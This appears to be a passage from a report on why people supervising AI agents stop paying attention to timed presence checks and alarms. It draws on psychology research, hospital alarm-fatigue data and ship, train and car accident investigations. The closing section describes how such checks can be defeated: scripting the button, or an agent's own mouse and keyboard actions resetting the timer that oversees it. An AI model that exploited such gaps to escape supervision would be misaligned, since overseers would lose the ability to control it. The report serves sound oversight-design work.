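| OpenAI's Control Room | Order to stop, or failure of Control Room | Stop order takes effect within 35 s | None | No further model output |
| Astra in ChatGPT and Codex | Monitor pauses a task | None | Optional alerts to the organisation | Task stays paused |
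| Astra through the API | Monitor flags a task | None | Optional alerts to the customer | Task stops, for requests that support stopping |
| Watch mode | User inactive or away from the page | Period of inactivity | None | Agent pauses |
| Claude Code, manual approval | Agent proposes an action | None | None | Agent waits |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | None | From the classifier to the user | Agent waits, or the process ends if there is no interface |
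| Amazon Bedrock Agents | Agent proposes a function call | None | None | Call waits for a decision |

None of these systems regularly checks that a person is present and then contacts someone else if that person doesn't respond. OpenAI's paging rules include other people and a deadline, but they take effect only when a monitor detects something. Watch mode checks that the user is present but doesn't contact anyone else if they aren't.

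The evidence for this absence is limited. It comes mainly from documents OpenAI and Anthropic had published by November 2026 and from press coverage of them. It leaves out many other developers and the agents that companies build for their own use, whose on-call arrangements rarely become public. An engineer could build such a check from an ordinary timer and a paging service, so some companies may already use one without announcing it.

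## Why does attention to a repeated alarm fade?

Habituation, long watches, false alarms and trust in a reliable machine can each lead the overnight engineer to press her button without reading the log. A colleague watching her could not tell which was the cause. Experiments can separate the causes because attention returns under different conditions for each. Attention lost to habituation returns when the sound changes, and attention lost to a long watch returns after a rest. If false alarms were the cause, it returns when the alarm becomes more accurate, and if trust was the cause, it returns when the machine's reliability starts to vary.

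### Habituation

In 1956 Sharpless and Jasper repeatedly played the same brief tone to sleeping cats and recorded the electrical activity of their brains. The first tones produced bursts of arousal, which became shorter with repetition and then stopped. The response came back after minutes or hours without the tone, and a sudden, very different stimulus could also restore it. Ear fatigue cannot explain recovery after a different stimulus, because another stimulus does not rest the ear.

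*Habituation revisited* (Rankin and colleagues, 2009) lists the features of habituation, as revised at a 2007 meeting of researchers who study it in many species. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) summarizes the ten features. The response to a repeated stimulus weakens until it levels off, and it recovers at least partly when the stimulus stops. After several rounds of repetition and rest, it weakens faster or further than before. An engineer back from a week's leave might therefore look up at the first few chimes, but stop doing so sooner than she did before her leave.

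Frequent stimuli make the response fade faster, although it also recovers faster afterwards. Weak stimuli also make it fade faster, while very intense ones may cause no visible decline. This makes routine checks hard to design, because people quickly get used to a sound gentle enough to hear all night. Repetitions after the response has levelled off may still delay its recovery.

The decline is also fairly specific, so someone who no longer reacts to one chime may still react to another. An unfamiliar sound can briefly restore the response to the old one, though this effect wears off too. Some changes last for days or weeks, a feature that the 2009 revision added. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation learned in one setting may not carry over to another, so an engineer who ignores the chime at her usual desk might notice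 it in a different room.

Some of the best evidence in people comes from studies of computer security warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed people repeated warnings while tracking their brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second showing and kept falling with later ones.

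That study left open whether a night's sleep would undo the effect. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), therefore scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements with a camera. Each day the participants saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed colour, gained a symbol, or moved as they appeared. The researchers used new pictures of software each day as a baseline to separate the effect of repetition from the general tiredness of lying in a scanner.

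The average number of fixations, the brief stops the eyes make on an image, fell from 9.1 on the first day to about 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. It faded more slowly for the warnings that changed. These results measure looking, and a person may need fewer glances at a familiar picture while still taking it just as seriously. Participants in the scanner also had no way to obey or ignore a warning.

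Vance and colleagues' second experiment tested obedience. Students downloaded and ranked three apps a day on their own phones for three weeks, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and had quizzed them to check that they knew all four. The analysis covered 102 students.

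At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same style of warning refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing refused 76%. Refusals fell even though the students saw fewer than five warnings on an average weekday. The overnight engineer would answer 16 checks in eight hours.

Habituation may not account for the whole drop from 87% to 55%. The apps were safe, so a student who ignored a warning came to no harm and could learn that the warnings were false. Both groups had that experience, so the 21-point gap between them at the end is better evidence of habituation than the full 32-point drop.

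A habituated person can also miss a change in a message's contents. Vance and colleagues summarise an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, who showed people the same dialog box repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third.

### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols tended to miss more echoes as a watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a device he described in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one each second, and occasionally made a double step. Observers watched for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double step.

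The observers missed roughly 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. No alarm sounded during the test, so time on watch was enough to cause the decline without habituation to an alarm or experience of false alarms. Half an hour's rest between half-hour spells prevented the decline, and a telephone call in the middle of the watch temporarily reversed it.

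Later researchers asked whether observers had become less able to tell signals from the background or more reluctant to report doubtful ones. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting mistaken reports as well as missed signals. If an observer reports fewer real double steps and also fewer imaginary ones, they have become more cautious, and their eyesight and concentration may be as good as before. Much of the decline turned out to come from this caution, because people who learn that signals are rare demand more evidence before they report one.

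Some tasks do reduce people's ability to tell signals apart. Raja Parasuraman showed in 1979 that this happens mainly when events come quickly and observers must compare each one with a standard held in memory. Reading an agent's log meets both conditions, since entries may arrive every few seconds and the engineer has to remember what a normal one looks like.

Psychologists also disagree about why the decline occurs. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in 2008 that watching for rare signals is hard, stressful work that uses up mental resources. On the older view, the task is so dull that the mind wanders. Both accounts imply that performance should worsen within a single watch and recover after a break, but they differ on whether giving the observer an extra task would worsen or improve performance.

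### Learning from false alarms

People also stop responding to an alarm because they learn that it is usually false. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. In 1995 Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students a demanding main task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true, depending on the group. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, so those with the 25% alarm answered about a quarter of the time. Most of the rest answered either every alarm or none.

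This differs from habituation in what restores the response. A new sound should help someone who has habituated, but someone who has learned that three alarms in four are false will soon find that the new one is false just as often. They should respond more if the alarm becomes more accurate, even if it sounds the same.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes.

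Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms of six types, all of which warned of an abnormal heart rhythm, and found that 88.8% were false. The figure does not cover the other two and a half million alarms. One patient, whose heart signal was faint in most of the sensor readings, produced 45% of the alarms that the nurses judged. Even if every one of that patient's alarms was false, nearly 80% of the other patients' alarms were too.

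| Alarm | What it is meant to detect | Alarms judged | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Heart quivering instead of pumping | 158 | 32.3% |
| Asystole | No heartbeat | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Run of fast beats from the lower chambers | 3,861 | 86.8% |
| Pause | Three seconds without a beat | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Run of beats from the lower chambers at 50 to 100 a minute | 4,361 | 94.8% |
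| Ventricular bradycardia | Slow beats from the lower chambers | 1,260 | 96.7% |

Many false alarms had trivial causes. A patient brushing their teeth could shake the wires enough to make the signal look like a lethal heart rhythm. Other alarms were correct but useless. One patient had a lasting irregular heartbeat, with a pulse that hovered just above the monitor's limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and over six days the monitor produced about 211 alarms an hour for a condition the nurses already knew about. Reviews often count both kinds together. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* does this when it reports that up to 85–99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant.

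Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after a monitor repeatedly warned of a slow heart rate before the heart stopped. No one working on the unit that day remembered hearing the warnings, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Their finding does not settle whether the nurses had habituated to the sound, had learned to disbelieve it, or were busy with other patients.

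It is harder to show that more alarms cause worse responses. Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and reported in 2015 that the nurses responded more slowly when they had recently faced more alarms that needed no action. That fits alarm fatigue, but a nurse with many alarms may also have sicker patients and less time. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* points out that simultaneous alarms from several patients force nurses to choose which to answer first, and even a nurse who chooses well will be slow to reach someone. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have no agreed measure of alarm fatigue and lack good evidence of how strongly it depends on the number of alarms.

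*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* describes a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital. Those who worked more than eight days a month reported about as much alarm fatigue as those who worked fewer. This could mean that exposure matters less than people think, or that even the part-time group had heard enough alarms for their response to level off. The result is also uncertain because the sample was small and the nurses rated their own fatigue.

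If alarms cause the problem, removing them should help, and hospitals can remove some. After the San Francisco count, the hospital silenced alarms for runs of only three to five abnormal beats. Drew and colleagues also calculated that if the ventricular tachycardia alarm waited until a run had lasted ten seconds, it would sound for 85% fewer of the true episodes, nearly all of which end by themselves. A 30-second wait would remove still more alarms, but it would also delay the alarm for the 12 episodes that lasted that long, all of which were life-threatening.

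It is less clear whether such changes make nurses respond faster or keep patients safer. In a 2018 randomised trial, Bonafide and colleagues had staff on children's wards use their daily safety meetings to discuss the patients with the most alarms. Alarms fell for the children discussed, but the overall rate on the wards did not change noticeably. In a 2016 review, Paine and colleagues found several promising ways to reduce alarms and called for more rigorous studies, including of unintended harm. The case for cutting useless alarms is still strong, but it rests more on the time they take from nurses and the sleep they take from patients than on proof that attention recovers.

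Computer security teams also receive many false alarms. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and said that 83% were false. Vectra AI sells alert-handling software and so has an interest in such numbers, but they are of the same order as the hospital's. An engineer who supervises AI agents is likely to work with similar monitoring tools.

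### Rare faults

People can also overlook a fault while actively searching for it, if faults are rare enough. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a task like airport baggage screening, in which people looked for a tool among jumbled pictures of objects. Searchers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

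Searchers who seldom find anything give up sooner and answer "nothing there" more readily. Some of their misses may come from pressing the wrong key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff reported in 2007 that when people could correct their last answer, they recovered most of the rare targets they had missed, which suggests that they had noticed the target just after pressing the key. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that the chance to correct helped much less with harder images, because the searchers had stopped looking too early.

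The effect depends on how often the searcher finds something. It doesn't involve false alarms, so a more accurate alarm would not help. It affects people who read a log conscientiously as well as those who have lost interest.

### Complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested complacency in 1993 with simulated cockpit tasks. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants were supposed to catch the faults that the system occasionally missed.

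Participants who also had to handle the steering and fuel caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. Participants who only watched the gauges caught nearly all of them. So the failures were easy to see, and the others missed them because they were attending to their other tasks. Conklin and colleagues also conclude from the wider literature that complacency grows when the operator has other work and when reliability is constant.

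Complacency therefore works in the opposite direction from the cry-wolf effect. People learn to ignore alarms from a monitor that is often wrong, but they also stop checking for problems when a monitor that is nearly always right stays silent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend this concern to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that long use also erodes the skills a supervisor would need to step in.

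The psychologist Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency" because a missed failure doesn't prove that the operator was checking too little. An operator who checks a reliable gauge only as often as its reliability warrants will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. To show complacency, researchers would first have to work out how often the operator should have checked.

### When is it rational to ignore an alarm?

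Moray's point applies to alarms in general. If 89% of alarms are false, a nurse who hurries to every one wastes most of her effort, and the patients she leaves behind may suffer. *Habituation as optimal filtering* also argues for habituation, using examples from much simpler organisms. Mimosa leaves fold when touched but reopen in steady rain, because a folded leaf cannot gather light. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond creature, contracts when disturbed but resumes feeding if the disturbance keeps recurring. In both cases, keeping up the defence would probably do the organism more harm than good.

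The same reasoning gives a rule for the engineer. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *c* the cost of checking it, and *L* the loss if she ignores a real one. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that a monitor sends a supervisor 200 alerts in a month and that one of them is real. Checking an alert takes five minutes, and checking the real one prevents all the damage. If she ignores it, she will spend 600 minutes restoring records. Checking all 200 alerts would take her 1,000 minutes, so she saves 400 minutes by ignoring them all. She would break even if one alert in 120 were real.

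Her decision is correct for 199 alerts out of 200, but she catches none of the real ones. If the 600 minutes were the only damage, that would be acceptable, and the company should switch the monitor off. But customers also lose orders and have to re-enter their details. Suppose they and the company lose another 19,400 minutes this way, for a total of 20,000. Counting everyone's losses, checking is worthwhile as long as at least one alert in 4,000 is real. Ignoring the alerts saves the engineer 400 minutes but leaves everyone together 19,000 minutes worse off.

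The objection is therefore right about the engineer's incentives and gives a good reason not to blame her, but it does not show that the safeguard works. Conklin and colleagues make a similar point about a submarine technician whose display is full of alerts that will never clear. The display's history makes it reasonable for him to disbelieve an alert, but doing so is catastrophic when a real intrusion occurs.

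People in experiments also behave less rationally than the objection supposes. Some students in Bliss's experiment had an alarm that was true 75% of the time. If they could not tell true alarms from false ones, a student who answered every alarm would be right 75% of the time, while one who answered a random three-quarters of them would be right in 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 of cases, or 62.5%. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, matching the alarm's reliability is therefore worse than always answering. For an alarm that was true only 25% of the time, matching would be worse than never answering.

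Which alarms a person groups together also matters. On the San Francisco wards, accelerated ventricular rhythm needed no treatment even when the alarm was true, so ignoring it carried little risk. The ventricular fibrillation alarm was true in two cases out of three, and the condition kills within minutes. A nurse who learned from the 89% average would treat the two alarms alike. People can learn to tell alarm types apart, and Conklin and colleagues cite evidence that security analysts do, but habituation to a shared beep does not depend on what the beep means.

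When the engineer ignores alerts, she also stops finding out whether they were real. Her estimate that one in 200 is real comes from the months when she still checked. If the company then gives the agent a new model or wider permissions, the true figure might rise to one in 20, and she would find out only after the agent had caused damage.

### What to expect of a presence check

The half-hourly button is an odd case for these theories. Its chime is never a false alarm, because it signals only that 30 minutes have passed, but it almost never coincides with anything that needs her attention. It most resembles the alarms of the patient with the irregular heartbeat, which were accurate but gave the nurses no new information.

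If habituation is at work, the engineer will probably stop looking up within days or weeks, and sooner if the chime is soft or frequent. She will probably start looking up again after some time off, or if the company changes the sound. She may still press to acknowledge the chime even when she doesn't look up, because otherwise the system wakes a colleague.

The vigilance decrement would show up within a single night, with slower responses and more overlooked log entries towards morning. A chime might revive an engineer who is drifting off, as a telephone call revived Mackworth's observers. The designer therefore faces a trade-off between the two causes, since more frequent chimes break up the monotony but also speed up habituation.

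Bliss's result predicts that she will answer every time, as people do with an alarm they have found to be accurate. The rare-target effect is more worrying. Over 200 nights she answers 3,200 checks. If she reads the log at each one and finds only one real fault, faults are about thirty times rarer than the rarest targets in Wolfe's first experiment, where people already missed 30% of them. Complacency should make this worse when she has other work to do and the agent has run for months without a mistake.

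Her incentives also discourage reading the log. Pressing takes a second and saves a colleague's sleep, so it is always worth doing. Reading the log first might take three minutes, so over 3,200 checks she would spend 160 hours to avoid a ten-hour repair. If customers' losses were included, the reading would still be worth twice the time it took. But a sensible engineer who thought only of her own time would press promptly at every chime and never open the log, and the company's records would show a perfect response rate.

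## Do operators answer timed checks without paying attention?

Operators sometimes answer timed checks without paying attention, but accident investigators have found other failures too. Some crews switch the check off, and some checks accept a signal that requires no attention, such as the weight of a leg on a pedal. A person who is awake can also answer promptly and still miss the danger, as the overnight engineer would if she pressed her button without opening the log.

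### Ships with the alarm switched off

At 0330 on 16 March 2013, the cargo ship Danio ran onto rocks in the Farne Islands, off north-east England, at 8 knots. The chief officer was alone on the bridge and asleep. *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Danio* (2014), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, concludes that he probably fell asleep within an hour of taking over at 2300. If so, the ship sailed for at least three and a half hours, or about 28 nautical miles, with nobody keeping watch. An alert officer could have seen the islands' lighthouse for almost three of those hours.

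Danio had a working watch alarm that met the IMO standard. The owner had installed it eight months earlier, but neither the master nor the chief officer could remember anyone using it. A key was meant to ensure that only the master could change the settings, but the crew routinely left it in the panel. If switched on, the alarm would have alerted the master twelve and a half minutes after the last reset, even at its longest interval. MAIB thinks the first alarm on the bridge would probably have woken the chief officer before then.

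The ship's paperwork did not reveal this. A risk assessment from December 2012 listed the alarm as a safeguard against running aground, and a company audit found nothing wrong less than a month before the accident. The crew also falsified their records of hours worked. The chief officer had worked 17 hours on 14 March, but his record showed 14 hours.

MAIB points out that in automatic mode, the alarm would have come on with the autopilot. A month after the report came out, the IMO advised ships against using that mode. Even with its known gap, the mode would still have been better on Danio than relying on the crew to turn the alarm on, which nobody did.

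Other crews also sailed without using their watch alarms. The container ship in MAIB's *Grounding of feeder container vessel Coastal Isle* (2013) had two, and the crew was using neither. In MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Douwent on Haisborough Sand off Norfolk, England* (2014), the officer was alone and probably fell asleep with the alarm off. MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Ruyter* (2018) describes a master who left the bridge empty. The alarm could have alerted the chief officer, but it was also off.

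The practice continued after the alarm became compulsory on most ships. BBC Marmara ran aground off western Scotland in July 2021, and MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023) lists the watch alarm among the missing safeguards. Shipping Telegraph reports that the officer had been drinking and was asleep.

Habituation cannot explain these groundings, because the alarm was off. Irritation may explain why some crews turned it off, but Danio's officers had apparently never tried the alarm. A better sound or interval would therefore have made no difference on Danio. Removing the key from the panel might have helped, as might an auditor who checked the panel as well as the paperwork.

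### Checks that take no attention

Company rules required the crew of the cargo ship Lysblink Seaways to use the watch alarm at sea, but they normally used a timer on the radar instead, because an officer could reset it without leaving the chair. The timer sounded quietly every six minutes and didn't alert anyone else if the officer failed to respond.

On the night of 17 February 2015, the chief officer drank about half a litre of rum before his midnight watch. MAIB's *Grounding of Lysblink Seaways* (2015) reconstructs what followed as the ship left the Sound of Mull, in western Scotland:

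| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0155 | The radar alarm sounds, and the ship changes course |
| About 0200 | The officer becomes inattentive, in MAIB's judgement |
| 0211 | The ship strays more than 0.2 nautical miles from its route |
| 0212 | The officer resets the radar alarm but misses the turn due at that moment |
| 0222 | The ship passes the wrong side of a buoy |
| 0231 | The officer resets the alarm again and then steers hard to port |
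| 0232 | The ship hits the shore at 13.3 knots |

The alarm fell due every six minutes, or about five times between 0200 and the grounding. A record of the resets alone would have suggested that the officer was attending to the ship. MAIB compares the timer to the snooze button on a bedside clock.

The ship's electronic chart had a better alarm, which compared the ship's position with the planned route. The ship crossed that alarm's limit 21 minutes before it hit the shore, but the crew had silenced the sound. The limit was badly chosen, because parts of the route ran within 0.2 nautical miles of land. Even so, the alarm could detect that the ship was off course, while the radar timer tested only whether someone could reach a button.

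MAIB thinks the proper watch alarm would have made the officer get up, and that he would then probably have noticed the missed turn sooner. That may be optimistic, because nearly three hours after the grounding his breath alcohol was still almost eight times the British limit for seafarers. However, if he had stayed in his chair, the alarm would have called someone sober.

A dead man's pedal can fail even when the driver takes no deliberate shortcut. On 31 January 2003, a passenger train from Sydney overturned on a curve near Waterfall at about 117 km/h, killing the driver and six of the 47 passengers. *Waterfall*, the NSW Ministry of Transport's final report on the railway safety investigation, finds it highly probable that a medical condition incapacitated the driver soon after he left the station with full power on. The pedal should then have braked the train, because it was meant to trigger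 the brakes if pressed too hard or too lightly.

The driver weighed about 118 kg. Investigators put three police officers of similar height and weight in a train simulator and asked them to act as if asleep or unconscious. Their legs were heavy enough to hold the pedal in the middle position with both feet on it or, in one posture, with a single foot. Tests on a moving train confirmed that the simulator was realistic.

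The pedal also took much less force to hold than to press. Across the six pedals the investigators measured, a driver needed 84 to 96 newtons to set the pedal, but it released only when the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. A limp leg might therefore hold down a pedal that it could not have pressed.

In 1988, the year these trains entered service, an instructor had warned the railway in writing that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. The manufacturer could not reproduce the problem at first. In 1991 it accepted that a driver heavier than 115 kg could theoretically hold the pedal this way, but the pedal's safety function stayed the same. The periodic maintenance test showed that the pedal responded to a conscious person, who pressed it until a light came on.

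Some drivers defeated the pedal on purpose. Investigators heard that these drivers wedged the stick of a red signalling flag between the desk and the pedal. All 29 cars in a random sample had wear marks consistent with this account, although maintenance staff may have made some of them. Drivers could also use a hand control instead of the pedal, and there were reports of elastic bands and bags on it.

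Equipment in the cab can reset a timer as well. At 2.28 a.m. on 17 August 2014, two freight trains collided at Hoxie, Arkansas. The engineer and conductor of the southbound train had fallen asleep, and both died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains*, the locomotive had both an alerter and an automatic horn sequencer, which sounds the horn in a set pattern. Sounding the horn restarts an alerter's countdown, so the alerter was ineffective while the sequencer was running.

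ISHN's *NTSB to railroad industry* (2015) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board found that crew members could reset the alerter's countdown with actions that don't show they are engaged. In February 2015, the board sent urgent recommendations to the US railway regulator and industry bodies.

Sleepy people may also reset an alerter themselves. After a 1990 collision at Sugar Valley, Georgia, the safety board urged the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to determine the best alerter design. According to NTSB (1999), the FRA replied in August 1997 that research had begun on a modification to stop engineers from resetting alerters while dozing. The FRA considered the problem real enough to fund a prototype, but this doesn't show how often engineers reset alerters while dozing.

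One idea was to require some thought to answer the alerter. *Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* (Dattel, Popkin and Pollard, 2002) compared a standard alerter with a simple mental task in sessions of four or eight hours, by day and by night. This first phase of the study had only four participants, all students, so we can't tell from it how working engineers would respond.

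### Awake drivers who answer and look elsewhere

The Didcot driver cancelled two warnings in quick succession without checking the signal ahead. The driver was awake, heard the horn and was able to respond, so a louder horn or a shorter time limit would not have addressed the problem. The driver could cancel a warning by pressing the button without looking at the signal.

There is little direct evidence from train cabs that habituation explains such cases. The FRA tested a small number of engineers in a simulator for *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (2024) and did not observe it. This is evidence against alarms in a cab quickly losing their effect, but it is weaker evidence about drivers who have heard the same alarm for years. The FRA recommended further observations on working locomotives.

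Cars provide much better data on how a person's responses change. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the study jointly. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At the time, the system checked for attention by sensing turning force on the steering wheel.

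If the sensor detected too little force, the car displayed a message to turn the wheel slightly and flashed a blue light. This first reminder was silent and could last about 15 seconds. The car then beeped once, and later twice. If the driver still did nothing, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The timing varied with the road and the driver's behaviour, and the car sometimes skipped stages.

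The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings. All but 72 ended at the silent reminder. The researchers estimated the weekly rates as follows:

| Week | Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Lockouts, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The rate of silent reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. If drivers had just become more or less attentive, both rates should have moved in the same direction. The pattern fits drivers who had learned how long they could ignore the car's reminders before it escalated to a stronger warning.

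Data on the drivers' hands support the same conclusion. In the first week, drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the warnings, so most warnings went to people who were holding the wheel but not turning it enough. By the fourth week, that share had fallen to 43%. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a warning ended than they had in the first week. Around the silent reminders, the share of time they spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by nine percentage points.

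They also found several ways to satisfy the sensor. In about two-thirds of cases, they nudged the wheel, usually by hand but 126 times with a knee or another part of the body. In another 14%, they turned a small dial on the steering wheel, which the system also accepted.

This is different from habituation, in which the response itself would weaken. Drivers took just under three seconds to put a hand back on the wheel in both the first week and the last, but what they did between responses changed. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that if a system trains people to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel, they will do exactly that.

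The reminder could draw attention away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a silent reminder and 56% of the time during it, because many looked at the display instead.

The study had only 14 drivers, and one of them caused 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts may be largely due to one person learning to avoid them. Mueller and colleagues analysed behaviour only during the warnings and for ten seconds before and after them, which leaves out most of the driving. They had no comparison group of drivers using Autopilot without reminders, who might have paid even less attention. They also did not measure whether the distracted drivers missed hazards.

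A companion study suggests that this distraction also occurs in other makes of car. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, followed 29 people driving a Volvo with a similar system. The drivers ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the automation on than without it. A group that drove after a software update had changed the attention reminders was still distracted more than 30% of the time. The researchers could not tell whether the update had any effect.

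### Watching hands or eyes

A sensor in the steering wheel can trigger a reminder for a driver who is watching the road with still hands, but not for one who is reading a phone while pushing the wheel with one knee. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes could correct both mistakes. It also needs no response from an attentive driver, so that driver would have no routine to learn and no reason to glance at a display.

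Cameras are also an imperfect check on attention. Mueller and colleagues filmed their drivers and had trained staff review the video frame by frame, but they still lacked usable data on where the driver was looking for 1,229 of the 3,786 silent reminders, partly because of darkness and sunglasses. A camera built for the purpose might do better, but a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. The researchers note that no system on the market can determine what a driver is thinking.

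Having a camera also does not guarantee a good safeguard. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reported that many vehicles did not adequately monitor whether the driver was looking at the road or ready to take over, and that many gave reminders too late or too gently. The ratings come from an insurers' institute, so they do not bind carmakers as a regulator's order would.

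Railways are now considering the same change. In July, FRA (2026) published work by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute on cameras and sensors for detecting fatigue, distraction or inattention in the cab. The agency says systems developed for cars need testing on railways before use and may need changes to suit an engineer's tasks. An engineer has to look at gauges and controls as well as the track, so a rule that treats every glance away from the windscreen as distraction would produce many false alarms.

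### Do timed checks prevent accidents?

The best evidence that they can comes from the Waterfall train crash. The train had a dead man's pedal but no vigilance device, which would have required a new action from the driver. Investigators estimated that about 68 seconds passed between the driver's last likely action and the train passing the signal near the crash site. According to a calculation commissioned by the public inquiry, a vigilance device would have slowed the train enough to keep it upright. The calculation used the train's speed and timing and the settings of a device already in use on other trains in the state.

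This calculation covers a single train, and the margin was narrow. Only the more advanced devices, whose timing depended on the train's speed and the driver's actions, could complete their warnings and brake in under 60 seconds. The NSW Ministry of Transport warns that a rollover could develop faster on another train or stretch of track, so it does not regard a vigilance device as a fully reliable replacement for the pedal.

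For ships, the evidence is mostly investigators' judgement that an alarm would have woken someone, as on Danio. That judgement is plausible, because the alarm is designed to detect a sleeping officer and calls a second person if the first doesn't wake. But such judgements don't show how many groundings the alarms prevent across a fleet.

MAIB's accident figures look as if they could. In a 2004 study of accidents between 1994 and 2003, the agency found nine groundings in which fatigue had probably played a part. In eight of them the officer was alone and asleep on a ship that had no watch alarm or was not using it. To learn anything about the alarm from this, one also has to know how many ships sailed safely without one. Suppose that the ninth ship did have its alarm on. Let *q* be the share of the groundings that happened without a working alarm, here 8/9, and *p* the share of all comparable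 night watches kept without one. The risk without an alarm, relative to the risk with one, is then

(*q* ÷ *p*) ÷ ((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

If half of all watches had no working alarm, the ratio is 8, which makes the alarm look very effective. The ratio falls to 1, meaning no apparent effect, if eight watches in nine had none, and to about 0.4 if 95% had none, which would make ships with an alarm look more dangerous. The share of watches without a working alarm in those years is unknown, but it was probably high, because the IMO standard applied only to equipment installed from July 2003. Nine accidents are also too few for a firm estimate.

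Better figures on alarm use would not by themselves show whether the alarm prevents groundings, because crews that switch it off may also neglect other precautions. Danio's crew, for example, also kept no lookout, relied on an unapproved electronic chart and falsified their hours. If this pattern is common, ships with the alarm off will run aground more often even if the alarm itself is useless.

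Prevented accidents are hard to count because they often leave little evidence. If an alarm wakes a ship's officer at two in the morning, the officer can correct the course and carry on. There is no damage to investigate, and the officer has a good motive for not admitting to having slept. Train brakes leave more evidence when they come on, but counting stops doesn't give the number of prevented collisions. The driver may only have been slow to press the button, or may have been asleep with a clear line ahead.

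The Autopilot study found some evidence in the devices' favour. Drivers nearly always responded before the car escalated its warnings, and the warnings escalated less often as the weeks passed. IIHS quotes Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, as concluding that escalating reminders are very effective at changing behaviour but need better safeguards to ensure that the change makes drivers more attentive.

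### What carries over to supervising AI agents

An engineer supervising an AI agent has the same reasons as a ship's officer to switch off a check, and often an easier way to do it. Claude Code, for example, has a setting that turns off all its permission prompts. The ship cases suggest that a company relying on a check should verify that it is on, which Danio's auditor evidently did not do.

The overnight engineer could also write a short script to press the button for her, a software version of the flag stick. A company might try to prevent this by counting ordinary keyboard and mouse activity as a sign that she is there. But some agents operate a computer through the same keyboard and mouse commands. If the agent worked on her machine and the timer did not distinguish its clicks from hers, the agent would keep resetting the check on itself, much as the horn sequencer did at Hoxie.

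She would have many chances to learn the timer. The Autopilot drivers averaged about 276 warnings each over their month. At 16 checks a night, she would reach that number in a little over 17 nights. Her schedule is also easier to learn than Autopilot's because it never varies.

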